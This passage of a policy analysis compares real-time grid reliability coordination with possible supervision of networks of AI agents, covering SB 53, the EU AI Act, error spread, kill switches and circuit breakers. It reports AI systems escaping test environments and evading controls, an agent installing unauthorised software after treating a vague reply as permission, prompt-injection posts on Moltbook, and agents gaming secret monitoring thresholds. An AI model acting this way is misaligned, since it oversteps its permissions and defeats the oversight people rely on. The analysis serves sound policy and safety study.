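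The grid meets all six premises in the slow phase of a cascade, at least when the coordinator's tools work and the utilities can carry out its orders quickly. In the fast phase, it fails the premise about time. Coordinators also do some harm, as in the disputed power cuts in Louisiana, but cutting off 100,000 customers for a few hours does far less harm than a blackout affecting 50 million people.

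### How governments supervise AI now

California's main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Shavell's factor of who knows more about the risk would lead to a similar division of work. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later rules, much as inquiries do on the grid. New York and Illinois have enacted comparable laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI.

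SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can submit reports too. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* exempts the reports from public-records requests but requires the office to publish an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law.

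The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths, injuries, catastrophes, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An analysis for the California Legislature described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). Although the harm had crossed from one organisation to another, California said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI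 asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The state's response was typical of after-the-fact supervision. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November, about four months after the breach, the state sued, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit may make OpenAI and its competitors more careful, but nothing in this process could have stopped the models in July.

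The European Union's AI Act grants more powers on paper. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and safety components of electricity networks. Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Deadline or power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
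| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report within 15 days, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Main high-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | In force |
| California's proposed shutdown power | The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Recommendation, not law |

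Article 73 depends on the high-risk category, so the postponement leaves it with little to apply to yet. Once it applies, an authority that receives a report will have seven days to take measures, which can include a recall. Providers must also have established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that this can be difficult with agents, because the harm may result from a model, external tools and several companies' systems acting together. The Act does not specifically require the provider of a high-risk system to report the findings of its investigation.

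Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. This duty covers some of the models on which agents run, but no part of the Act deals with agents as such. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Act does not define an agent, and the EU's AI Office had issued no specific guidance on agents by early 2026.

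Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them while they are running, through a "stop" button or something similar. The company using the system must suspend it if certain risks appear. However, Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear duty on that company to put in place the oversight measures the provider specifies. Article 14 is among the postponed rules, and it gives the button to the company using the system, not to a regulator.

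Regulators have slower ways to stop an AI system. They can recall it, which takes it off the market altogether, and in some circumstances they can ask online services to block the interfaces through which other programs reach it. A reliability coordinator can give each company a different order within minutes. Staffing also limits regulators. The AI Office had about 125 people in late 2025, spread over six units with many other duties.

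California may go further. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations that would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would need independently verified plans for containing risks and shutting down their models. The state would also set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development and deployment, and be able to cap the use of AI to design its successors. Governor Gavin Newsom had recently signed SB 813, on organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors, but neither bill creates the shutdown power.

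The recommended power would make California a real-time supervisor of individual developers. To use it, the state would have to learn of an emergency while it was happening. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident that poses no imminent risk of death or serious injury. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, but developers would still have to notice a problem before they could report it, and in July the problem had already reached another company's servers by then.

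## Whether agent networks fail as grids do, and who could see it

Three of the six premises for a real-time authority concern the network it would supervise: harm spreads between operators, no operator sees the whole, and someone can measure the danger early. On a grid, physics guarantees that harm spreads, because power from a lost line moves at once to the remaining lines, whoever owns them. Nothing comparable forces a fault in one AI agent to reach another. Whether a fault spreads depends on what the agents read, trust and share, so the evidence has to come from experiments and incidents.

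### How errors spread inside a team of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in teams of agents built with six widely used software frameworks. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually produced output that repeated the notice or relied on it, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the others' work. Where all the agents read one another's messages, this took three message steps or fewer.

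Two of the frameworks use a central agent that hands out the work and collects the results. In both, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team. An error that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of the agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. The central agent could limit the spread of a worker's error because the other workers received it only if the central agent passed it on.

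The experiment probably overstates how easily errors take hold. Developers train agents to follow their operator's instructions, and the false notice was in those instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it usually did not reach the final result.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They ran 260 combinations of model, team design and task set, each with the same computing budget. They found that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator.

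Those figures are weak evidence of contagion because they estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so no error could pass from one to another; the software only joined their answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the growth in errors did not predict performance by itself, though it was associated with somewhat worse results on tasks that a single agent already did well.

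On average, a single agent completed 46.6 per cent of the tasks, independent teams 37.0 per cent and centrally coordinated teams 46.3 per cent. Having a coordinator check the work recovered what the independent teams lost, but the coordinated teams used almost four times as much computing as a single agent and did no better overall.

The models in these tests date from 2025. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but they may not be better at catching one another's. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that scale can make things worse. It reports that large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while small ones kept more independence. It suggests that a capable model gives more persuasive reasons for its answer, right or wrong, so other agents defer to it more readily.

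*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a failure in daily use that looked different from either experiment. A university laboratory was running six agents, one of which recommended installing a software tool. An oversight agent objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed with the objection. The oversight agent then told the first agent to stand down, and it acknowledged the instruction. Six hours later the head forwarded an article about the tool for discussion and then wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking". The first agent treated this as permission. Over the next twelve minutes it installed 107 unauthorised components, overwrote the list of its own 17 skills and tried to run a command as system administrator, until the head noticed and told it to stop.

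The oversight agent found part of the damage about 18 hours later, and a fuller review found the rest within days. One agent did the damage, and no error spread from agent to agent. The only safeguard against that agent using the tool was a message that nothing enforced.

### Whether harm crosses between organisations

All of these failures happened inside a single system. Two other known cases crossed an organisational boundary. One is the break-in of July 2026, when two OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's servers, but that was an intrusion rather than an error passing from one agent to the next.

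The other concerns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites a count of 506 posts in 72 hours that were meant to plant instructions in the agents reading them. Some were duplicates from one user. A flaw in the site also let people alter posts after others had read and checked them. The count shows that strangers' agents are exposed to one another, but it doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

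Cases are scarce partly because companies have rarely connected their agents to anyone else's. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 firms seldom built systems of connected agents even internally, apart from coding tools that divide up a task. Agents that dealt with the public mostly had narrow jobs, such as reading claim forms. This is changing. In January 2026, for example, Mastercard began letting some Australian cardholders authorise agents to make purchases.

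Older kinds of automation show that harm can spread between companies even when their programs exchange no messages. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in areas with two or three competitors, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. The programs reacted to one another's prices without being told to collude. Automated trading also contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased about $1 trillion from American share prices. Language-model agents that set prices or trade would be connected in the same way.

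Agents may also fail together because they have something in common. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, models a population of agents built on one underlying AI model. Dividing the agents into separate groups can limit contagion, but in the paper's analysis some risk remains until someone prevents the original fault or removes the shared dependence. The Virginia data centres behaved like this in July 2026, when they all reacted to the same dip in voltage rather than to one another.

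The first premise is therefore well supported for agents inside one system and for trading and pricing programs across companies. It is a reasonable expectation for language-model agents run by different organisations, but there is little direct evidence yet.

### A fault that neither provider sees growing

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, uses a branching process to show when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. The fault tends to grow if each faulty agent affects more than one further agent on average, and dies out if the average is below one.

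Suppose two providers run agents that exchange work. Before anyone corrects it, a faulty agent misleads on average 0.8 other agents at its own provider and 0.4 at the other, and each of those does the same. Each provider can trace faults only among its own agents, where they appear to die out. After ten steps, one fault leads to an expected 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.1, new faults. Across both providers, each fault causes 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 more, so the expected number after ten steps is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.

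| Step | Faults A can trace through its own agents alone | All faults at A | All faults at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 6.19 |

Provider A has a clue by step 5, when it has almost four times as many faults as can be traced to its own records. But the count barely moves at first, and A could easily take the surplus for new mistakes. Only someone with both sets of records could see that A's faults had gone to B and come back. MISO and PJM were each in a position similar to A's in 2003.

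Chance makes the growth harder to spot. If each faulty agent misleads a random number of others, following a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, about 69 per cent of single faults die out by themselves, even in this network. Three faults in a row would all die out about a third of the time. A few harmless incidents are therefore poor evidence that a network is safe.

The providers also need each other to fix the problem. If both improve their checking, each has to bring its internal figure from 0.8 to below 0.6, but if A acts alone, it has to get its figure below 0.2. A could spend heavily on its own agents and still receive faults from B.

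The numbers are invented, and real faults would not spread at a constant rate. People would notice some faults, and agents that had already encountered an error might respond differently if they saw it again. But the example only requires the internal figure to be below one and the combined figure to be above one, which could be true of many networks.

A similar problem can arise inside one company. In *EAIR* (2026), which tests simulated workplaces, agents made payments within their own approval limits, but their combined payments exceeded the organisation's cap. Under stronger pressure to perform, they paid out more and checked the payment history less often. Suppose ten agents may each spend $5,000 and the company's cap is $30,000. If each spends $4,000, every agent is within its limit but the company is $10,000 over its cap. The transmission operators in the three-line example had the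 same difficulty, since each saw a safe flow on its own line.

A company can add up its own payments, but separate companies have no shared ledger. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs, identity checks and monitoring stop at its own boundary and do not work together by default. If the organisations have joined a shared marketplace, its operator could require them to report and could monitor activity across all of them. The open internet has no such operator.

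Some firms already have a partial view. A payment network sees purchases by many companies' agents but doesn't know why the agents made them. A company that supplies an AI model handles requests from many customers' agents, but it cannot see agents that run on a rival's model or on one that users have downloaded. Customers may not want either firm to look more closely.

The premise that no operator sees the whole network therefore looks sound for agents, perhaps sounder than it was for the grid in 2003. Coordinators then had the right to most of the data they needed and mainly failed to connect it, whereas nobody has collected the equivalent data for agents.

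### Indicators without tested limits

A coordinator can act before a failure because it can compare the flows it predicts with known ratings. It can also detect bad data, because the flows on the lines into a city have to add up to what the city imports. No physical law connects one agent's report to another agent's actions in this way.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose signs that a supervisor of an agent marketplace could monitor. Their main worry is that a group of ordinary agents might together acquire dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. The signs include a rapid increase in transactions between agents, one group gaining an unusual share of computing power or other resources, the rate at which agents create new tools or new agents, and clusters of agents that have begun to work together in a stable way.

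Each of these could be a warning, but each also has ordinary causes:

| Sign | What it might mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions between agents rise sharply | Agents are reacting to one another in a loop | A sale, a deadline or a news event |
| One group holds an unusual share of resources | The group can resist correction or shut out others | A company has won many customers |
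| Agents create many new tools or agents | The network is gaining abilities that nobody has tested | Programmers are using agents to write software |

Tomašev and colleagues give no values for these thresholds, and one that seemed sensible one year could be useless the next. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that supply tools to agents. The share of servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. An alarm set at, say, 30 per cent would have gone off because programmers had adopted coding agents.

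Payments look more promising, partly because money is easier to check than text, since every payment leaves one account and enters another. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, suggests tracking what share of all transactions agents make, how concentrated agents are in particular markets or hours, and how closely their actions are correlated. But the study leaves open how much concentration would make a cascade likely, and it lists the point at which agent activity turns from a contained risk into a systemic one as a question for future work.

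The nearest thing to a calculated limit comes from Xie and colleagues. In their model, an error starts to grow if

*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts an error from another agent whose message it reads, and *δ* is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in a given round. The quantity *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected, and equals the number of agents minus one when they all read each other. For teams of that kind, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025, so agents rarely dropped an error once they had adopted it. With five agents, the left side would be 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 60 times the right.

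The formula fitted the spread of the planted errors closely, but it is not yet a limit that a supervisor could use. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* and *δ* from the spread of a known error, while a supervisor would need the values before an unknown error spread. The values also differ between team designs, and nobody has estimated them for agents that belong to different companies. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it, *ρ* is zero and the formula predicts no growth, yet the error in their chain still reached about 92 per cent of the agents by passing from one to the next.

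Faults are also harder to recognise among agents than on a grid, because an agent can rely on a false statement without repeating any of its words, whereas a breaker is either open or closed. *CASPIAN* (2026) notes that most work on tracing failures in agent teams has analysed records afterwards, and proposes instead to track how agents influence one another through messages, memory, tools and code while they run. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits messages into separate claims and blocks those that contradict what it has already confirmed. It prevented the error from taking over in at least 89 per cent of runs. Both methods need access to the agents' internal traffic, which a company has for its own team but nobody has for a whole network.

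No one has validated a threshold for any of the proposed signs against real failures across organisations. That would require a record of such failures, like the one grid engineers got from the inquiries into the 2003 and 2011 blackouts, which gave them real events to simulate. Even with that record, grid coordinators disagree about how much overload a line can bear, so supervisors of agents are unlikely to have precise limits soon.

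This doesn't rule out measuring danger in narrower settings. A marketplace could cap total spending by agents, because the operator can easily add it up and choose the cap. It is much harder to say how many agents can safely read one another's messages.

### Where the comparison with a grid fails

Agents are easier to supervise than a grid in some ways. When a power line trips, nobody can keep its load from moving to other lines, but when an agent stops, its work goes elsewhere only if someone has programmed the system to send it there. Operators can also reroute, queue or refuse messages, so a network of agents can avoid the overloads that drive a cascade on a grid.

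Operators can also pause an agent, replace it or restore an earlier version, which usually does much less harm than cutting off a neighbourhood's electricity. But an agent may have committed its owner to a purchase or sent confidential data to another company, and restoring an earlier version undoes neither. Other agents to which it has delegated work may also keep running after it is paused. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any system for stopping agents to track everything those agents have started elsewhere and to include a safe way of resuming.

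A company can copy its whole team of agents into a test environment, plant an error and see how far it spreads. Grid engineers can do this only in simulation. However, the company can't copy other companies' agents, so it has to guess how they behave. Copies also share flaws, so a company that runs a thousand copies of one agent may have the same fault in all of them.

Copies also make agents harder to count. A grid supervisor knows how many power stations there are and who owns them. On Moltbook, security researchers traced about 1.5 million agents to only around 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. An agent that its owner deletes and restarts may look like a new one, and one owner can present many agents as independent. A measure such as "share of transactions by one group" means little if the supervisor cannot tell who belongs to the group.

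Generators in an Interconnection have to run in step, but most agents can work at their own pace, and a network of agents that splits into separate parts may lose little. The comparison with a grid is closest where agents respond at once to a common signal, especially a price. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest insurer on the same morning, that insurer may raise its price, and the agents may then all move to another. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of loop as a risk for marketplaces with many consumer agents.

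Agents can adapt to being watched, and this difference from grids weakens the third premise most. A transmission line does not reduce its flow because it is near an alarm level, but Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just under any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. They recommend that supervisors change what they measure and keep the triggers secret, as financial auditors do.

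People on the grid also respond to limits, as coordinators' reluctance to set IROLs shows. But utilities can at least obey a published limit. A company whose agents crossed a secret limit could complain, as Entergy did after the Louisiana power cuts, that nobody had told it about the limit. Secrecy makes a limit harder to evade, but it also leaves an honest company unable to make sure it complies.

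## Whether a coordinator of agents could act in time, and at what risk

A supervisor with a reliable warning sign would still need time to act on it. The example of two providers whose agents exchange work gives a rough idea of how much. Each faulty agent misleads 1.2 others on average, so one fault leads to about 1.2ⁿ new faults at step *n*. The number of new faults per step reaches 1,000 after about 38 steps, by which time the original fault has misled about 6,000 agents in all.

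A step is the time an agent takes to read a message, act on it and pass something on. Nobody has measured this for agents of different companies, and it could be from seconds to days. A few seconds is plausible, because the agent that ignored its instructions in a university laboratory installed 107 software components in 12 minutes, about one every seven seconds.

| Agents that each faulty agent misleads | Steps until the fault misleads 1,000 agents a step | Time at one minute a step | Time at five seconds a step |
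|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 38 | 38 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| 1.5 | 17 | 17 minutes | 85 seconds |
| 3 | Between 6 and 7 | Just over 6 minutes | About 30 seconds |

Grid operators have at most 30 minutes to end the most dangerous kind of breach, and in Louisiana the danger lasted 33 minutes after the order. If each step takes a minute and the number of agents a fault misleads per step grows by a factor of 1.2, the fault would be misleading about 240 agents a step by the time of a 30-minute response, and about 410 by the time of a 33-minute one. If each step takes five seconds, the fault would have reached nearly every agent it could before either response.

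Much of the time also passes before anyone could notice the fault. Suppose a supervisor can't tell it from ordinary mistakes until it misleads 100 agents a step. With a growth factor of 1.2, that takes 25 of the 38 steps. The remaining steps leave the supervisor 13 minutes to act at the slower speed and about a minute at the faster one.

### Detecting, deciding and halting

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's own research jobs and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring model inspects the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can send a suspect job's ID to the control system. The next time the job requests model output, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if it doesn't.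 The delay comes from a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

But grid operators have to detect the problem, study it and give the order, as well as carry it out, before the time runs out. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the controls on its restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). At five seconds a step, the 15 minutes before the alert would be 180 steps, almost five times as many as the fault in the example needs.

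Hiring more people would not solve this. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply a principle of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. They turn this into a condition for supervising agents:

human variety × amplification ≥ agent variety

Amplification is the factor by which software multiplies the number of cases the staff can handle. Suppose four operators can each judge 30 cases an hour, and the agents produce 12,000 cases an hour that need a decision. The staff can handle 120 of them, so the software has to settle the other 99 percent, an amplification of 100. Telukunta and colleagues reviewed 22 tools for managing agents and found that none fully covered failures that arise between agents.

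In a fast outbreak, only automatic devices could act, as in the fast phase of a cascade on the grid. One advantage with agents is that operators can make them wait. If a marketplace held each message for a minute whenever traffic looked abnormal, a five-second step would last 65 seconds, and the three minutes in the example would become about 40. The delay would give people time to study the fault, though it would not correct it.

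A marketplace could also end an outbreak without stopping all traffic. Blocking a quarter of the messages at random would cut the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.9, and the fault would die out. If blocking began when the fault was misleading 1,000 agents a step, the fault would still mislead about 9,000 more before it disappeared. Blocking half the messages would reduce that to about 1,500.

### Whether an order would reach the agents

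Reid and colleagues divide networks of agents into three tiers by how much governance the participants share. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop any of them itself. Where several companies' agents meet under agreed rules, as in a marketplace, the companies can include a rule that agents must obey a coordinator. On the open internet, nobody can impose that rule.

A coordinator also has to know whom to call. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent in a market an unforgeable identifier, listed in a central directory and tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The same would apply to agents created by other agents, and unregistered owners could not take part. NERC's registry of companies does a similar job on the grid. Owners are also much easier to track than agents, since one person may run dozens of agents, as on Moltbook.

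If an agent's owner did not respond, other companies could cut the agent off. The supplier of its AI model could refuse its requests, and the cloud company could shut down the machine it runs on. A payment network could block its purchases. Websites can also block it. In September 2026, according to TechSpot, Amazon was blocking Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's.

These levers are weaker against open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and run a copy on their own computers that no supplier can switch off. A coordinator could still order registered companies to refuse messages from such an agent, much as a grid coordinator can disconnect a power station whose operator ignores its orders. But the agent's owner could then present it under a new name, which isn't possible with a power station.

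Even so, a coordinator would not have to reach every agent to contain a fault. If it could halt a share *f* of them, the growth factor in the example would fall to 1.2 × (1 − *f*), which is below one when *f* exceeds a sixth. If each faulty agent misled three others, the coordinator would have to halt more than two-thirds. These thresholds assume that agents deal with one another at random. If unregistered agents dealt mainly with each other, a fault could keep growing among them even if the coordinator halted every registered agent.

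Legislators have only begun to create a duty to obey. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that under the bill the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend.

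The bill would give the department something like a coordinator's authority over developers, but its definition best fits a single misbehaving model. A fault can also spread among agents that are each doing what their developers intended, for example by acting on a notice from a regular supplier. The department probably could not order a halt in that case.

An American order would also have little force against a developer abroad, and the European Union has trouble with enforcement even within its own territory. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the European Commission can impose fines but depends on national authorities for physical coercion. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements, with ways of verifying compliance, so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. They leave open whether markets for agents would span countries or stay within them. A market confined to one country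 would be easier to halt but less useful to companies that trade abroad.

### The harm a coordinator could do

The cost of a mistaken halt depends mostly on how many agents it pauses. If pausing an agent costs its owner $50 an hour, pausing 1,000 agents for ten minutes costs about $8,300, which is worth paying for a 1 per cent chance of preventing a $1 million loss. Pausing a million agents for ten minutes costs about $8.3 million, so a 1 per cent chance of preventing a loss would justify it only if the loss were more than about $830 million. A coordinator can therefore afford many mistaken small halts but very few large ones.

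Some agents do work that can't wait, such as blocking fraudulent payments or ordering medicines for a hospital. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a general pause. Utilities similarly rank their circuits to protect essential services, but Entergy lost much of that protection in Louisiana when it had to switch to a faster method of cutting power. Someone would have to decide in advance which agents were essential, and every company would have a reason to call its own essential.

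Shutting down a whole model is an especially blunt measure. If a million agents run on a model and 1,000 of them are faulty, the shutdown stops 999 healthy agents for each faulty one. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that proposals for kill switches don't make clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

A coordinator can also fail. OpenAI's system refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is sensible in a laboratory, where the main loss is research time. If a coordinator for a whole economy worked this way, one software fault or successful attack would stop every agent at once. A power grid keeps running when its coordinator fails. MISO's monitoring software was out of action for much of the afternoon of 14 August 2003, and the power kept flowing, but nobody was watching for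 the danger.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or a group of agents could capture the central infrastructure and then disable its safeguards, bypass them or use them as a weapon. Agents might also manipulate the control-room staff or overwhelm them with information, so Tomašev and colleagues want ways to protect the staff too.

The coordinator's own officials could misuse its power too. Because they could cut off any company's agents, they could pressure a newspaper or a political opponent's business without ever issuing an order. Grid coordinators have less scope for this, because they aren't allowed to trade in the markets they run and their orders concern flows and voltages that others can check afterwards. A coordinator of agents would be acting on signs that nobody has yet validated, so it would be harder to tell an honest mistake from an abuse of power. If a marketplace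 ran the coordinator, it would sometimes have to decide whether to halt a competitor's agents, and few competitors would trust it to decide fairly.

### Central and local control

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that tightly coupled systems and complex systems need to be run in conflicting ways. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another quickly with little slack, so staff have to respond at once in a prescribed way, which favours central control. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody planned, so the people closest to the trouble need freedom to investigate. Perrow thought no organisation could meet both needs at once, and concluded that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations.

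Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple, a combination that suits central control. Networks of agents are surely complex, since one agent can affect another through a message, a shared document or a price. The agents' owners can partly control how tightly coupled these networks are. Holding messages for a minute or payments for an hour loosens the coupling and leaves more room for local judgement. Such delays would remove much of the case for a central authority, but also some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

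Emery Roe and Paul Schulman argued that one organisation can combine the two kinds of control. For *High Reliability Management* (2008), they spent several years studying the control room of the California Independent System Operator, starting around the time of the state's electricity crisis. They found that its operators combined knowledge of grid-wide patterns with detailed knowledge of particular situations, and adapted as conditions changed. The operators could improvise a solution when they had many options, but resorted to commands such as load shedding when conditions were volatile and options few. So a central control room was exercising the kind of judgement that Perrow had associated with local control.

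Their finding is good evidence that a central authority over a complex grid can work, but it is less encouraging for agents. The operators knew their grid from long experience, and Roe and Schulman warned that reliability suffers when engineers and policymakers push operators into unfamiliar conditions. Agent networks change within months as companies replace their models, and nobody has spent years running one that crosses company boundaries.

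A control room whose staff lack that experience could give a false sense of safety. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *KEEPING AN EYE ON AI* that overseers need both the understanding to recognise when they should act and the power to do so, because otherwise they are responsible for harm they can't prevent. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from slower work such as retraining a system or enforcing regulations. A new coordinator could begin with the slower work, where its inexperience would do less damage.

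### China's experience with automatic halts

Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic halts, which they call circuit breakers. China introduced one for its stock markets at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5 per cent from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first day of trading, the market fell through both limits. On 7 January it did so again within half an hour of opening, and prices reached the second limit within a minute or two of trading resuming after the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

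A common explanation is that the rule sped up the selling because traders rushed to sell before a halt could lock them in. Economists call this the magnet effect. The market was already falling, so it is hard to tell how much the rule added. American exchanges set their limits at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. In March 2020 the American market reached the first limit on four days but did not reach the second. The wider gap between limits probably helped, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

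A marketplace for agents could have the same problem if agents can predict a halt and would lose by it. A shopping agent that expects trading to stop has a reason to buy immediately, and thousands of similar agents may reach that conclusion in the same second. An agent that is only passing on a false notice gains nothing by hurrying, so the magnet effect is mainly a danger where agents compete over prices or scarce goods. Keeping the limits secret would reduce the rush, but it would also make it harder for honest companies to stay within them.

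### Designs for supervising agents

Researchers have proposed or described several ways to supervise networks of agents, and they differ in how quickly they act and who has to cooperate.

| Design | What it does | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered circuit breakers | Slow down some agents, then pause all non-essential activity if necessary | The operator of the marketplace |
| Shutdown that reaches sub-agents | Stops an agent and all the work it has delegated | Every company that accepted the work |
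| Population caps | Limit how many agents an owner or a network may run | Whoever admits agents to the network |
| Several coordinators | Let more than one independent body order a halt | The coordinators and the companies they direct |
| After-the-fact supervision only | Investigates, penalises and compensates | Owners, insurers and courts |

Tomašev and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers that begin by raising fees for particular fast-moving agents or limiting how often they can act, and end with a pause of the whole system. Each halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full activity would resume once analysts had classified the problem and contained it if necessary. This design fits the arithmetic above best, because its early tiers gain time when they are needed and do little harm when triggered by mistake. An agent would also have little reason to rush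 to act before a small rise in fees. But the design depends on thresholds that nobody has tested.

Telukunta and colleagues suggest a slower version of the same idea for a single company. The company sets an error budget, the number of poor decisions its agents may make in a given period. As the agents use up the budget, the company gives them less autonomy, for example by requiring approval for actions they could previously take alone.

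Agents delegate, so a shutdown has to reach their sub-agents too. Suppose an agent gives work to three others, each of them gives work to three more, and so on for four levels, for a total of 120 sub-agents. If the record of one of the first three is missing, that agent and its 39 descendants keep running, a third of the total. The records would have to be most reliable near the top, and every company in the chain would have to keep them in a form the others could use.

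Population caps limit the damage a fault can do but may not stop it from spreading. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar measure, quarantining agents and restricting their resources if one of them creates new agents too fast. The growth formula of Xie and colleagues, with the rates they measured, implies that an error would grow even between two agents that read each other's messages. A cap of ten agents per group would still be useful if the groups were separate, because a fault in one group could then mislead only ten agents rather than 10,000.

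Tomašev and colleagues also want several independent bodies with the authority to intervene, which would make capture harder. They don't say what should happen when these bodies disagree. On the grid, coordinators that disagree must act as though the emergency exists. Suppose three coordinators of agents each catch 80 per cent of real faults and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless events, and that their mistakes are independent:

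- If any one of them can order a halt, together they catch 99 per cent of faults and wrongly halt 3 per cent of harmless events.
- If two have to agree, they catch 90 per cent of faults and wrongly halt only 0.03 per cent of harmless events.
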